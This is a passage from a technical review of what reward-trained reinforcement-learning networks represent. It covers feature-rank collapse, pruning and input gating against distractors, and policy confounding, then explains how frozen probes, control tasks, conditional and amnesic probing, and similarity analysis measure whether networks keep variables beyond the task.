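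They also counted how many singular values exceeded a fixed threshold, without dividing by the total, so that the count would fall to zero if all the features did. Reward density made a large difference. In games with frequent rewards, the rank tended to rise sharply early in training, presumably because the network was learning to separate similar-looking screens with different values. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, some agents' features collapsed almost completely.

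The worst case was QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns with many separate outputs. The analysis of the head's weight vectors suggests why. When rewards are absent, every output has a target of zero, and each one pushes the features towards zero along its own weight vector. With enough outputs, the vectors span every direction and protect none. In an idealised version with infinitely many fixed outputs, Lyle and colleagues show that the features evolve as

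$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}\,\Phi_0,$$

where $\Phi_0$ holds the initial features of all states and $P$ holds the transition probabilities. A pattern of features that transitions scale by a factor $\lambda$ decays at the rate $1-\gamma\lambda$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a pattern with $\lambda = 0.9$ still has a third of its size at $t = 10$, and one with $\lambda = 0.5$ has less than 1 percent. Slowly changing variables fade last, whether or not they matter to the task.

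Preserving the initial features can help such agents. Lyle and colleagues added ten extra outputs to Rainbow, an improved DQN, and trained them to reproduce scaled-up copies of their initial values. The agent did much better on Montezuma's Revenge and better overall across 57 games, though it learned more slowly on some, such as Asteroids. Giving the head direct access to the features of a fixed random network did not help, so the benefit came from how the extra outputs changed learning throughout the encoder, not from the random features themselves.

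Later work found a weaker link between rank and performance. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found that the two correlate only in restricted settings, such as Q-learning with one fixed architecture and ReLU units (units that output zero for any negative input). Changing the activation function or the optimiser could raise the rank without raising the score. The feature penalty in *DR3* (2021) prevented rank collapse in one Q-learning method, but in another it lowered the rank while improving performance. However, the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that very low rank reliably identifies agents that have failed to learn, and that nobody has established whether units stuck at zero cause the collapse or result from it.

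The problem also occurs in policy networks. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) reports falling rank and growing capacity loss in both the actor and the critic of PPO agents. More passes over each batch of data can speed up the decline. In the extreme case, the actor's action probabilities became the same in every state, and its performance collapsed.

Rank is also an imperfect guide to how general a representation is, because it counts directions rather than variables. An encoder could place all 20 fruit–colour pairs at different points along one line. This representation would have a rank of 1 and still keep every distinction, though a linear probe could not read them all. Conversely, a high-rank representation could consist mostly of noise.

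### Reward as the only guide to relevance

Other experiments look at inputs instead of features, and ask whether maximising return is enough to pick out the variables that a task needs.

Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used iterative magnitude pruning. They trained an agent, deleted the 20 percent of its weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. Ten rounds of this leave about 11 percent of the weights. At around this point, in several simulated robots, some inputs had lost all their connections to the network, but the agents still learned to perform as well as unpruned ones. A walking robot, Walker2D, needed only 11 of its 22 inputs, while the four-legged Ant needed 22 of 28.

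Some of the deletions have a clear physical meaning. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, pruning removed the cart's position and speed and kept only the pole's angle and angular velocity. In a maze with patrolling enemies, it removed the inputs for squares that the enemies could never reach. In a simplified Space Invaders, it kept information about an enemy bullet only when the bullet was one step from hitting the agent. Unpruned networks could learn the maze and pole-balancing tasks from the surviving inputs alone, which confirms that those inputs were sufficient.

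Reward training had therefore left information about which inputs were relevant in the sizes of the weights. But the unpruned networks still had connections to the irrelevant inputs, and removing them took repeated pruning. The outcome also depended on the scale of the initial weights. One standard initialisation gives smaller weights to layers with many inputs, so pruning removes too much from those layers for reasons unrelated to the task. Vischer and colleagues found that agents trained to imitate an expert tolerated more pruning than agents trained by reward, perhaps because an agent that explores needs some weights early in training that it can do without later.

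Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, tested a gentler method. They multiplied each input by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and is the same for every observation. They trained the gates using only the usual reinforcement-learning loss. They added 40 distractors to each of 12 simulated control tasks. Twenty were random noise, and 20 were fixed functions of the agent's actions, with no influence on rewards or on the relevant variables. They trained agents with PPO and two off-policy actor-critic methods, SAC and TD3, using ten random seeds.

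Ordinary networks did consistently worse with the distractors than networks that received only the relevant variables. Adding the gates removed much of that difference. On a reaching task that the agent learned well, all but two gates ended near 0 or 1. On a difficult swimming task, the gates stayed at intermediate values, though the values were still higher for relevant inputs than for distractors. Training the gates on either the actor's loss or the critic's worked, but training a single set on both gave returns close to zero, apparently because the two losses pushed the gates in conflicting directions.

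A linear example shows why distractors are hard to discard even with unlimited data. Suppose a network has to predict $Y = mX + c$ and also receives a distractor $D$, a random number between 0 and 1. Because $D$ averages 0.5, it can partly stand in for the constant $c$, so the network gives it some weight at first. Gradient descent eventually brings that weight to zero, but the update equations that Senapati and Hanna give imply that the slowest part of the error shrinks about 15 times more slowly than it would without the distractor. Adding a gate speeds up learning.

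Training does act against an off-task variable in this case, because the distractor's nonzero weight adds error to the prediction and the loss pushes that weight down. In a deeper network, this pressure can stop once the head gives the variable no weight, even if the encoder still represents it. Gates and pruning act at the input, so they can block the variable before it reaches the encoder, but a gate at 0.02 still lets a faint copy through. Neither experiment probed the hidden layers to check which variables they represented.

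### Policy confounding

Reward training can also discard a variable that the task needs. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) attribute this to policy confounding, in which the agent's own behaviour creates a correlation that makes a necessary variable look redundant.

One example, Key2Door, is a corridor with a key at the left end and a door at the right end. In a later version, the agent observes its location, numbered 0 to 6, and whether it has the key. It starts at location 2 and can move left or right. Reaching the door with the key gives a reward of 1, reaching it without the key gives 0, and each step subtracts 0.01. The best plan is to go left for the key and then right to the door.

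At first the agent moves at random and sometimes arrives at location 6 without the key. It should go right if it has the key and turn back if it doesn't, so using the key variable increases its reward. As the policy improves, the agent nearly always fetches the key first. It has the key on 83.2 percent of its visits to location 6 when it moves at random, and on more than 99.9 percent once it picks the best action 90 percent of the time. Training batches from this part of the corridor then contain almost no examples without the key, and location alone predicts the reward. The policy can stop using the key variable there without losing reward. If it does, an agent placed at location 6 without the key goes right and earns nothing.

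Suau and colleagues call a representation minimal if it keeps only the variables needed to predict rewards and transitions in every state, as bisimulation requires. A $\pi$-minimal representation has to predict them only in the states that policy $\pi$ visits and for the actions it takes there. Past location 2, it can therefore omit the key, which a minimal representation must include. The $\pi$-minimal representation is confounded because location 6 predicts a reward of 1 when the agent has walked there by its usual route, but not when someone has put it there.

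The same process can also teach a network to represent variables that the task doesn't need. In a maze with a fixed start and a clock, an agent that always takes the same route can choose its moves from the time alone. Its representation could then contain the clock and omit the location, even though an agent that moves differently would need the location and have no use for the clock. Suau and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this in larger games, including agents that relied on a game's timer or on clouds in the background.

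Their experiments compared PPO with DQN in Key2Door and two other small gridworlds, with ten seeds each. One of the other two is the Frozen T-Maze, where a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals gives a reward. The agent learns to take a different path for each colour, so its location then reveals the colour. In the test version, a patch of ice pushes the agent from one path to the other.

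In all three gridworlds, PPO's test score rose and then fell as the agent settled on one route, while its training score stayed high. DQN's training and test scores both stayed high long after it had found the best route, because its stored experience came from many earlier policies. When the researchers cut that store from 100,000 steps to 10,000 in the Frozen T-Maze, DQN's test score fell too. Keeping 10 percent of its actions random prevented the drop. Replacing 20 percent of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in that maze, but random actions were not always enough in Key2Door.

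To check the explanation, they changed the remembered signal in the PPO agent's input and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Near the goals, the signal had almost no effect before training, a strong effect after 10,000 steps and almost none again after 100,000. At the start of the maze, its effect kept growing. This shows that the policy stopped using the signal where the agent's location had become a substitute for it. A probe might still be able to read the signal from the network's activations.

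### How the advantage function counters it

The form of the policy-gradient update affects how easily these habits develop. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) analyses an agent in Key2Door whose representation contains only its location. Under a random policy, going right at location 6 has an action-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. If updates use these raw values, every success makes going right more likely, while a failure changes nothing because it multiplies the gradient by 0.

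The advantage subtracts the average value of being at location 6, which is 0.695. Going right then scores 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it, so a failure now counts against the action, and by more than a success counts in its favour. Suau shows that for any representation $\Phi$, the advantage equals

$$A_\Phi(s,a) = \big(1 - P^\pi(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big),$$

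where $P^\pi(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$ is how often this state and action occur among all those that share the same representation, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average value of the others. The more common a case is, the less each example of it counts. Once the agent picks the best action 90 percent of the time, going right with the key has an advantage of only 0.006, while going right without it has −0.994. The thousandth success barely changes the weights, so it does little to strengthen the habit.

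The average is a baseline, so it doesn't change the expected gradient. It helps because batches are finite and may contain no examples of the rare case. Larger batches should therefore help an agent that uses raw values, and they did in two of the three gridworlds, though not much in the Frozen T-Maze.

In Suau's experiments, PPO and REINFORCE agents trained on raw action-values did poorly when a test forced them off their usual routes. Agents trained on advantages did well, and their action probabilities continued to depend on the key. PPO normally uses advantages but had failed earlier, probably because most PPO code rescales the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If nearly all the advantages in a batch are tiny, rescaling makes them large again. When Suau switched this step on in Key2Door, the agents failed the test.

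The formula assumes that action-values come at least partly from observed returns and so reflect the full state. If a network estimated them from the same limited representation, they would miss the same information. The three gridworlds were also built to expose policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusion about larger environments.

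## How frozen probes test for features beyond the task

A frozen probe could test whether the PPO agent in the Frozen T-Maze still represented the signal near the goals, where the agent no longer used it. But the probe's score would depend heavily on which states the researcher tested and what they compared the score with.

### The procedure

The researcher freezes the trained network's weights and runs an agent in the environment. At each timestep, they save the activations of one layer and the true value of the variable they care about, which a simulator can usually supply. They split the data into training and test sets, fit a small predictor to the training set, and score it on the test set.

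Probe data should be split into training and test sets by episode. Neighbouring steps of an episode often look almost the same, so with a random split of individual steps, a probe could do well by matching each test example to a near-copy in its training data. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) put 70 percent of episodes in the training set and the other 30 percent in the test set.

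The predictor is usually linear. It computes a separate weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. The common alternative is a small neural network with one or two hidden layers.

Accuracy alone is hard to interpret. If 90 percent of the fruit at a stall is edible, a probe can be 90 percent accurate by always answering "edible". Allchin therefore reports recovery:

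$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}},$$

where "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Recovery is 0 for a probe that does no better than this and 1 for a perfect one. For continuous variables such as position, researchers often use $R^2$, the share of the variance that the probe predicts, which is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

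A probe's score also depends on how much data it is trained on. *PhyLatent* (2026) fitted linear probes for physical variables to a frozen encoder called LeWM. The $R^2$ rose from 0.268 with 1 percent of the available training data to 0.744 with all of it. The encoder was the same each time, so two networks' scores are comparable only if their probes were trained on equal amounts of data.

### Holding the action fixed

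Even a minimal network can seem to represent more than its task requires. Suppose the four fruits at the stall are equally likely, and a network represents only whether each one is edible. A probe trained to name the fruit can answer A for every edible fruit and C for every poisonous one. It will be right 50 percent of the time, against a baseline of 25 percent. This gives a recovery of 0.33, all of which comes from information about the action.

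To avoid this leak, the researcher can probe the off-task variable only among states with the same optimal action. With only A and B, the baseline is 50 percent, and a probe that can read only the action also gets 50 percent, so its recovery is zero. The correction is small for Nissani's odd-or-even network. Its 72 percent accuracy is a recovery of 0.69 over the 10 percent baseline for guessing, and 0.65 over the 20 percent baseline for knowing only the parity.

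Other variables can leak in the same way. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) probed robot policies for information about whether an attempt was going well. A probe could predict this partly by recognising the task or the elapsed time, so the paper also tested the probe on pairs of states matched for task and timestep.

Even when A and B share an optimal action, a probe that tells them apart may not show that the network represents a feature beyond the task. The probe could be detecting how strongly the policy favours eating or, if the encoder also serves a critic, the difference in their values. Tray colour, or C versus D, would then be a better test of whether the network represents something that neither the policy head nor the value head needs.

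A more general solution is conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed for language models. The researcher picks a baseline $B$, containing information that should not count, and trains two probes. One gets $B$ together with the representation $\phi$, and the other gets $B$ with zeros in place of the representation. The result is the difference in performance:

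$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;0]).$$

Conditional probing can give a different result from probing the baseline and the representation separately and subtracting the scores. Suppose that some features in an early layer separate A and C from B and D. These features alone allow 50 percent accuracy at naming the fruit, and so does the best action alone, so subtraction gives zero. But the two together identify every fruit, so conditional probing gives the features a score of 50 points. To test for information beyond the head's full output, the researcher can use the action probabilities or predicted values as $B$.

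The choice affected conclusions about RoBERTa, a language model. The simpler comparison suggested that information about parts of speech faded in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the individual word faded, while information from the surrounding sentence lasted into deeper layers.

### What training added or removed

Suppose a linear probe can tell A from B with 65 percent accuracy in a trained policy and 80 percent accuracy in an untrained copy with random weights. The baseline is 50 percent, so recovery is 0.3 in the trained policy and 0.6 in the untrained copy. The distinction came from the input and the architecture, and reward training halved its recovery. Without the untrained copy for comparison, the 0.3 could be mistaken for evidence that training taught the network a distinction the task doesn't need.

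An untrained-network baseline keeps researchers from crediting training with features that random layers already provide. Researchers need to probe several untrained networks and several trained ones, because any single set of weights may happen to suit the variable.

A probe on the raw input covers a different possibility, that the variable was easy to read before the network did anything. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, extends this idea by placing every probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that some simple description of the input allows. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The normalised score is

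$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Recovery is the special case with majority guessing as the floor and perfect accuracy as the ceiling.

Garg applied this to Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, where players place discs and flip their opponent's. An early study had fitted linear probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Their accuracy was 74 percent, which was above chance (46 percent) but below the 80 percent reached by a predictor that knew only who had placed each disc and ignored all the flips. When a later study labelled the squares "mine", "theirs" or "empty" for the player to move, a linear probe reached 99 percent, against a baseline of 81 percent. The network did represent the effect of flips, but relative to the player to move, which the probes for black and white had not detected.

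The ceiling matters when the input doesn't fully reveal the variable, because less informative data can lower a probe's $R^2$ even if the representation is no worse. In another of Garg's experiments, small networks had to combine the results of several simulated studies. On a new, less informative type of data, the probe's $R^2$ for one important quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the range between floor and ceiling that the probe recovered rose slightly, from 78 to 82 percent.

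Allchin estimates a different kind of limit by training the same architecture directly on the correct labels. If the architecture can learn the variable this way, an inability to represent it can't explain a policy's low probe score.

### When the probe does the work

A powerful probe can learn to compute a variable that the network does not represent in a readable form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with a control task that gave each word in a vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

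A linear probe for parts of speech on the language model ELMo was 97.2 percent accurate on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer was 97.3 percent accurate on the real labels but 92.8 percent on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The second probe could therefore have got much of its score on the real labels by memorising words.

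Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Weight decay and smaller training sets could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably do so. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity, perhaps because individual words were easier to identify in the first.

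*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one because it gives each word one random label regardless of context. The ideal solution is therefore pure memorisation, unlike in the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels using the probe, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that has to memorise a lot scores worse, even if its final accuracy is high.

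Random labels also can't rule out that a probe for an off-task variable is reading only task information. For example, a probe that can read only whether a fruit is edible or poisonous would usually do better at naming real fruits than at predicting random labels. Its selectivity would therefore be positive, although the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property in question.

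Shuffling the real labels within groups avoids this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes language models to predict whether a hidden state from one point in their step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the success labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control. At the stall, the equivalent control shuffles fruit labels separately among the edible items and among the poisonous ones.

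### Whose play to test on

Data from the agent's own play shows what its network represents in the situations it normally encounters, but may vary too little to test for a variable. At location 6 in Key2Door, for example, a trained agent almost always has the key. A probe that always predicts "key" is therefore almost perfectly accurate there, though its recovery is zero, and there are very few examples without the key for a probe to learn from. An agent that moves at random arrives without the key often enough to fit and test a probe.

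The trained agent's own play can also make one variable predictive of another. In the Frozen T-Maze, a probe could predict the signal from the agent's location. To test whether the network retains the signal itself, the researcher needs states with the same location but different signals, which random play or deliberate resets can provide.

However, random play rarely reaches the later stages of a hard game, and it can put a policy in situations that its training never covered. It helps to use both kinds of play, as Allchin does. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) does too, testing linear and nonlinear probes on episodes from random and expert policies. It also fits a probe to three consecutive activation vectors, since one vector may not reveal a quantity such as speed. The trained and untrained networks should always be compared on the same states.

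### Present, easily read and used

A variable is present in a representation if the two share any mutual information, but that doesn't make the variable easy to read. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the original but is useless without the key.

They use a measure called $\mathcal{V}$-information instead, which counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract. Unlike mutual information, it can increase from one layer to the next. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, make the same point about training, which can make information more usable while leaving mutual information about the same. Training can also make information less usable. In the made-up example, the fall in recovery from 0.6 to 0.3 shows that training made A and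 B harder to separate linearly, but not that the information was lost.

A failed linear probe doesn't prove that a variable is absent. Suppose one feature is always 0 for fruit B, and is −1 for half the examples of fruit A and +1 for the other half. The feature identifies the fruit exactly, but a linear probe can only place one threshold along it, so it classifies at most 75 percent of the examples correctly.

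Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, found a similar failure in a network trained to compress chess positions into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. As training went on, a linear probe got worse at detecting from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen. But the reconstructed positions, which the network produced from those numbers alone, showed this more and more reliably. A small neural-network probe tracked this improvement more closely than the linear probe did.

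A negative probe result is more convincing when other kinds of evidence support it. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that position could no longer be decoded above chance from a PPO agent after the researchers removed an extra training loss for predicting it. The agent also did worse at its task, which makes it more likely that usable position information was missing.

A network may not use a variable in its decisions even if a probe can easily read it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network used a variable by erasing it from the activations and checking whether the output changed. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe could do noticeably better than guessing the majority class. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

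The table gives three of their results for the language model BERT when it could see the word it had to output. The recovery figures are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Erased variable | Probe recovery | Word accuracy before | After erasing it | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 0.89 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 0.53 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
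| Start of a phrase | 0.63 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes beat guessing by more when predicting the start of a phrase than when predicting the type of named entity, but only erasing entity type substantially hurt performance. Across all six variables in the study, probe accuracy had no clear relationship with how much a variable mattered to performance.

Erasure can leave nonlinear traces from which later layers recover the variable, and it can remove other features along with the intended one. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 directions and cut accuracy to 7 percent, but removing 738 random directions cut it to 12 percent, so most of the drop may have had little to do with grammar.

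Activation edits are a less drastic test. A researcher could shift the activations for fruit A along the direction that separates A from B, and check whether the action probabilities change more than they do after a shift of the same size in a random direction. In Allchin's hidden-state tasks, such edits redirected the actions of some policies far more often than random shifts did, but were no more effective than random shifts in other policies.

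These tests need careful interpretation for off-task variables. The correct action is the same for A and B, so a good policy should keep eating after an edit that changes one into the other. If it doesn't, the edit may have produced a combination of activations that no real fruit causes. But a policy can also rely on an off-task variable it doesn't need, as in Suau and colleagues' example of an agent that navigates by a clock.

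In chess, researchers can directly measure how much a concept matters to play. Pálsson and Björnsson retrained the evaluation network of Stockfish, a leading chess program, without positions that showed a particular concept, such as one side having a pair of bishops. Each retrained version played 9,000 games against the normal one. Leaving out the bishop pair lowered the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, by 21.7 points, and leaving out the knight pair lowered it by 10.0. Probes on the normal network detected the two concepts almost equally well.

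Across six concepts, the correlation between importance and linear-probe accuracy was 0.69. Subtracting the probe's accuracy on an untrained network lowered the correlation to 0.64, and the paper concludes that this baseline did not help. That is a fair criticism of using the baseline to predict importance, but not a reason to drop it for measuring what training added. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.92, was how much a neural-network probe's accuracy fell when the training data left the concept out, though six concepts are too few to rank the methods precisely.

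### Measuring without a probe

Representational similarity analysis compares representations without fitting a predictor. The researcher builds a matrix of the distances between a network's activations for every pair of states, then correlates it with the matrix from another network or with one that a hypothesis predicts. For example, a hypothesis might predict small distances between states with the same best action and large distances between other states.

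*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) groups similarity analysis with linear probes as a way to show that a variable is decodable, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose edible and poisonous fruits are 1 unit apart along one feature, while A and B are 0.01 units apart along another. The distance matrix will look almost exactly like that of a minimal network. But if the activations have very little noise, a linear probe can scale up the second feature and separate A from B perfectly. Probes are therefore better than similarity analysis at finding faint distinctions, but worse at showing which distinctions dominate a representation.

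Another option is to estimate mutual information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) does this to measure, for example, how much information an agent's features contain about which game level it is in. The estimator uses the distances between each data point and its nearest neighbours, so it can detect nonlinear relationships, and its results are in units of information.

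The true mutual information would often be of little use, because a network that gives every input a slightly different output preserves all the information. Estimates from limited data mostly detect differences that are large compared with the spacing between data points, so they too can miss a feature that changes the activations only slightly. Liu sorts the activations of V-JEPA 2, a video model, into eight groups and measures how much the group reveals about the type of action on screen. The results ranged from 0.036 to 0.117 bits. Sorting discards detail, so the full activations could contain much more.

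### An early test on Atari

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, built one of the first large benchmarks for probing game-playing networks. An Atari console keeps its game state in 128 bytes of memory, and they studied the games' code to work out which bytes held which variables. They labelled 308 variables across 22 games. These cover the positions of the player's character, enemies, small objects such as balls and missiles, and other objects, along with scores, clocks, lives and other details such as which bricks remain in Breakout.

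For each variable, they trained a linear classifier on the 256 outputs of a frozen encoder, using 35,000 frames for training and 10,000 for testing. They left out variables that barely changed and made sure no frame appeared in both sets. They scored each classifier by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

The study mainly compares ways of learning features without reward, but an appendix reports probes of encoders that PPO had trained for 50 million frames. The table gives average scores on frames from the PPO agents' play, with some random actions mixed in.

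| Encoder | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| None (always give the most common answer) | 0.11 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.38 |
| Trained by reward with PPO | 0.27 |
| Trained directly on the labels | 0.78 |

The reward-trained encoder scored below the untrained one in 20 of the 22 games, tied with it in Asteroids, and scored higher only in Tennis. Some of the largest drops were in games where the agent had learned nothing useful. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent earned no reward, and its encoder's probe score was 0.07, against 0.68 for random weights. Failed training doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because trained encoders also averaged lower than untrained ones (0.26 against 0.35) in the 17 games where agents earned a positive score.

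Low probe scores aren't enough to show that reward training discards whatever the task doesn't need. In Pong, the agent scored 21, the highest possible, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball. Yet the mean probe score was 0.09, slightly below the untrained network's 0.10. The policy probably represented at least some of the probed variables in a form that the linear classifiers couldn't read. The classifiers also treated each of up to 256 screen positions as a separate category, which is a hard test for a network that may only need to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle.

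The benchmark also doesn't separate the variables a game requires from those it doesn't, and it doesn't hold the best action fixed. The PPO encoder served both an actor and a critic, so the result can't be attributed to policy learning alone. Anand and colleagues call these findings preliminary, but the findings establish that reward training can make a wide range of game variables harder for a linear probe to decode than they were in a random network.

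Later work has extended these tools. Meng et al. (2023), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, applied the same probing method to 20 games with parts of the observations hidden. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses probes for reward and expert actions to predict how well an encoder will later support control. *OCAtari* (2023) extracts lists of objects, with their positions and categories, from memory values or from the screen. *JAXtari* (2026) provides Atari-style games with object lists and editable rules. These games run directly on the chips used to train networks, which makes large experiments faster.

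*HackAtari* (2024) is especially useful for studying off-task variables because it can change a game's memory as well as read it. In one game, overwriting ten bytes changes the colours of the cars. A researcher could then record an agent's activations on pairs of scenes that differ only in car colour and have the same best action.

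## What value learning and policy learning each keep

In the Atari probing study, the actor and the critic shared one encoder, so the low scores could have come from either. Two later studies separated policy learning from value learning. Halvagal and colleagues compared DQN with PPO in a maze. Garcin and colleagues gave PPO's actor and critic separate encoders and measured what each extracted. Both studies found that learning values and learning actions favour different information.

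### A maze with two kinds of equivalent places

The maze is a simulated copy of a labyrinth that neuroscientists used to study navigation in mice. Six two-way choices lead to a goal, which gives a reward of 1. The agent sees the maze from above and moves up, down, left or right. Each network has two convolutional layers followed by two layers of 128 units.

After training, Halvagal and colleagues recorded each network's activations for every position and subtracted the average. They then compared the activations for pairs of positions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In one set of pairs, both positions had the same optimal action. In the other, the positions were equivalent under a homomorphism, which can match different actions as well as different places. For example,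 two dead ends that branch off the same junction are equivalent even if the agent has to go up to leave one and down to leave the other.

In the DQN network, representational similarity was high for equivalent positions and low for positions that shared an action. The PPO network showed the reverse, and it grouped positions by action throughout its fully connected layers and in both heads.

The learning objectives may explain this. Equivalent positions are equally far from the goal, so they have the same optimal value. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. At 20 steps from the goal, the best move is worth 0.83 and a step backwards is worth 0.81. At 40 steps, the figures are 0.68 and 0.66. Most of the variation in the values DQN has to predict therefore comes from distance, and very little from the choice of move. PPO's policy head only has to output the best move, so it doesn't need information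 about distance.

### Ruling out other explanations

Halvagal and colleagues counted how many pairs of positions were equivalent and how many shared an optimal action, because if the two sets overlapped heavily, a network that grouped positions in one way would seem to group them in the other way too. They found that 2.4 percent of pairs were equivalent and 30 percent shared an optimal action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62 percent also shared an action, so a network that groups equivalent positions will show some similarity between same-action positions as a side effect. But only 5 percent of same-action pairs were equivalent, so PPO's grouping by action can't be a side effect of grouping by equivalence.

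DQN and PPO also differ in where their data comes from. To separate the effect of the data source from that of the objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with SARSA, which learns action-values as DQN does but uses data from its current policy as PPO does. They used a smaller maze with random starting positions, helped SARSA learn by adding rewards based on its distance to the goal, and retrained the other two networks on the same maze. SARSA grouped equivalent positions, like DQN, and showed only weak grouping by action. This is good evidence that the objective matters more than the data source, at least in this maze.

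The PPO network's encoder also served a value head, so the experiment did not test policy learning alone. Halvagal and colleagues infer that the policy's signal dominated, which fits with PPO's critic predicting values less accurately than DQN did. *Imitate Optimal Policy* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests policy learning without a critic, using REINFORCE in a small gridworld designed so that the agent visited all states equally often and each action was optimal in the same number of states. The last-layer features of states with the same optimal action became nearly identical.

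Zhou and colleagues saw the same convergence in a car-racing game but not in Breakout or Pong. They suggest that incomplete exploration and uneven sampling of states prevent convergence in more realistic environments. Policy learning can therefore group states by action without a critic, but the grouping may be complete only under unusually balanced conditions.

### Weaker patterns in Cartpole and Pong

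Halvagal and colleagues repeated their comparison on Cartpole and Pong, two tasks that have no exact homomorphism simple enough to compute. Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, has a left-right symmetry, and Pong has a top-bottom one, so they paired states with their mirror images as a partial substitute for the full set of equivalent states. They also grouped states by the action the trained policy chose, because they did not know the optimal action.

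In Cartpole, both networks had similar activations for states with the same action and opposed activations for states with different actions. DQN's lack of grouping by action in the maze is therefore not a general property of value learning. Only DQN had more similar activations for mirrored states than for random pairs. Grouping by action should instead make mirrored states less similar, because a mirrored pole normally needs a push in the opposite direction. PPO's actor and critic were separate networks in this task, so the critic's loss could not have shaped the actor's features.

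In Pong, DQN's representations were only slightly more similar for mirrored states than for random ones, and no more similar for states that shared an action. PPO grouped states by action only near the end of the network, and most strongly at the actor head. Similarity at the head is weak evidence about the encoder, because the head's outputs determine the action and so tend to be similar whenever the action is the same.

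### Both networks can contain both variables

A DQN can encode the best action even if its activations for same-action positions have low similarity. In the maze, 38 percent of equivalent pairs need different actions. The network solved the maze, so it must have represented the positions in each of these pairs differently, even though their activations were similar on average.

The usual DQN head is linear, so a linear probe could read the best action from the last layer at least as reliably as the agent chooses it. The PPO network's value head computes an estimate of value from the same features that the policy head uses, so these features must contain some information about distance. The two networks differ in how much of the variation in their activations each variable accounts for.

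This kind of imbalance is common in trained networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to compute two yes-or-no features of its input, one simple and one complex, and got both right on every test example. In the layer before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the complex one for about 5 percent. In a similarity analysis, the network's representations looked much like those of a network that had learned only the simple feature.

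Training order explains part of the gap between the simple and complex features. In the original experiments, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), training the network on the complex feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The simple feature was also available before training, since a linear probe could decode it from an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy. Halvagal and colleagues compared their networks before and after training, so they can rule out that the maze patterns were there from the beginning. But they used no probes, and the size of the patterns doesn't indicate how well either variable could be decoded.

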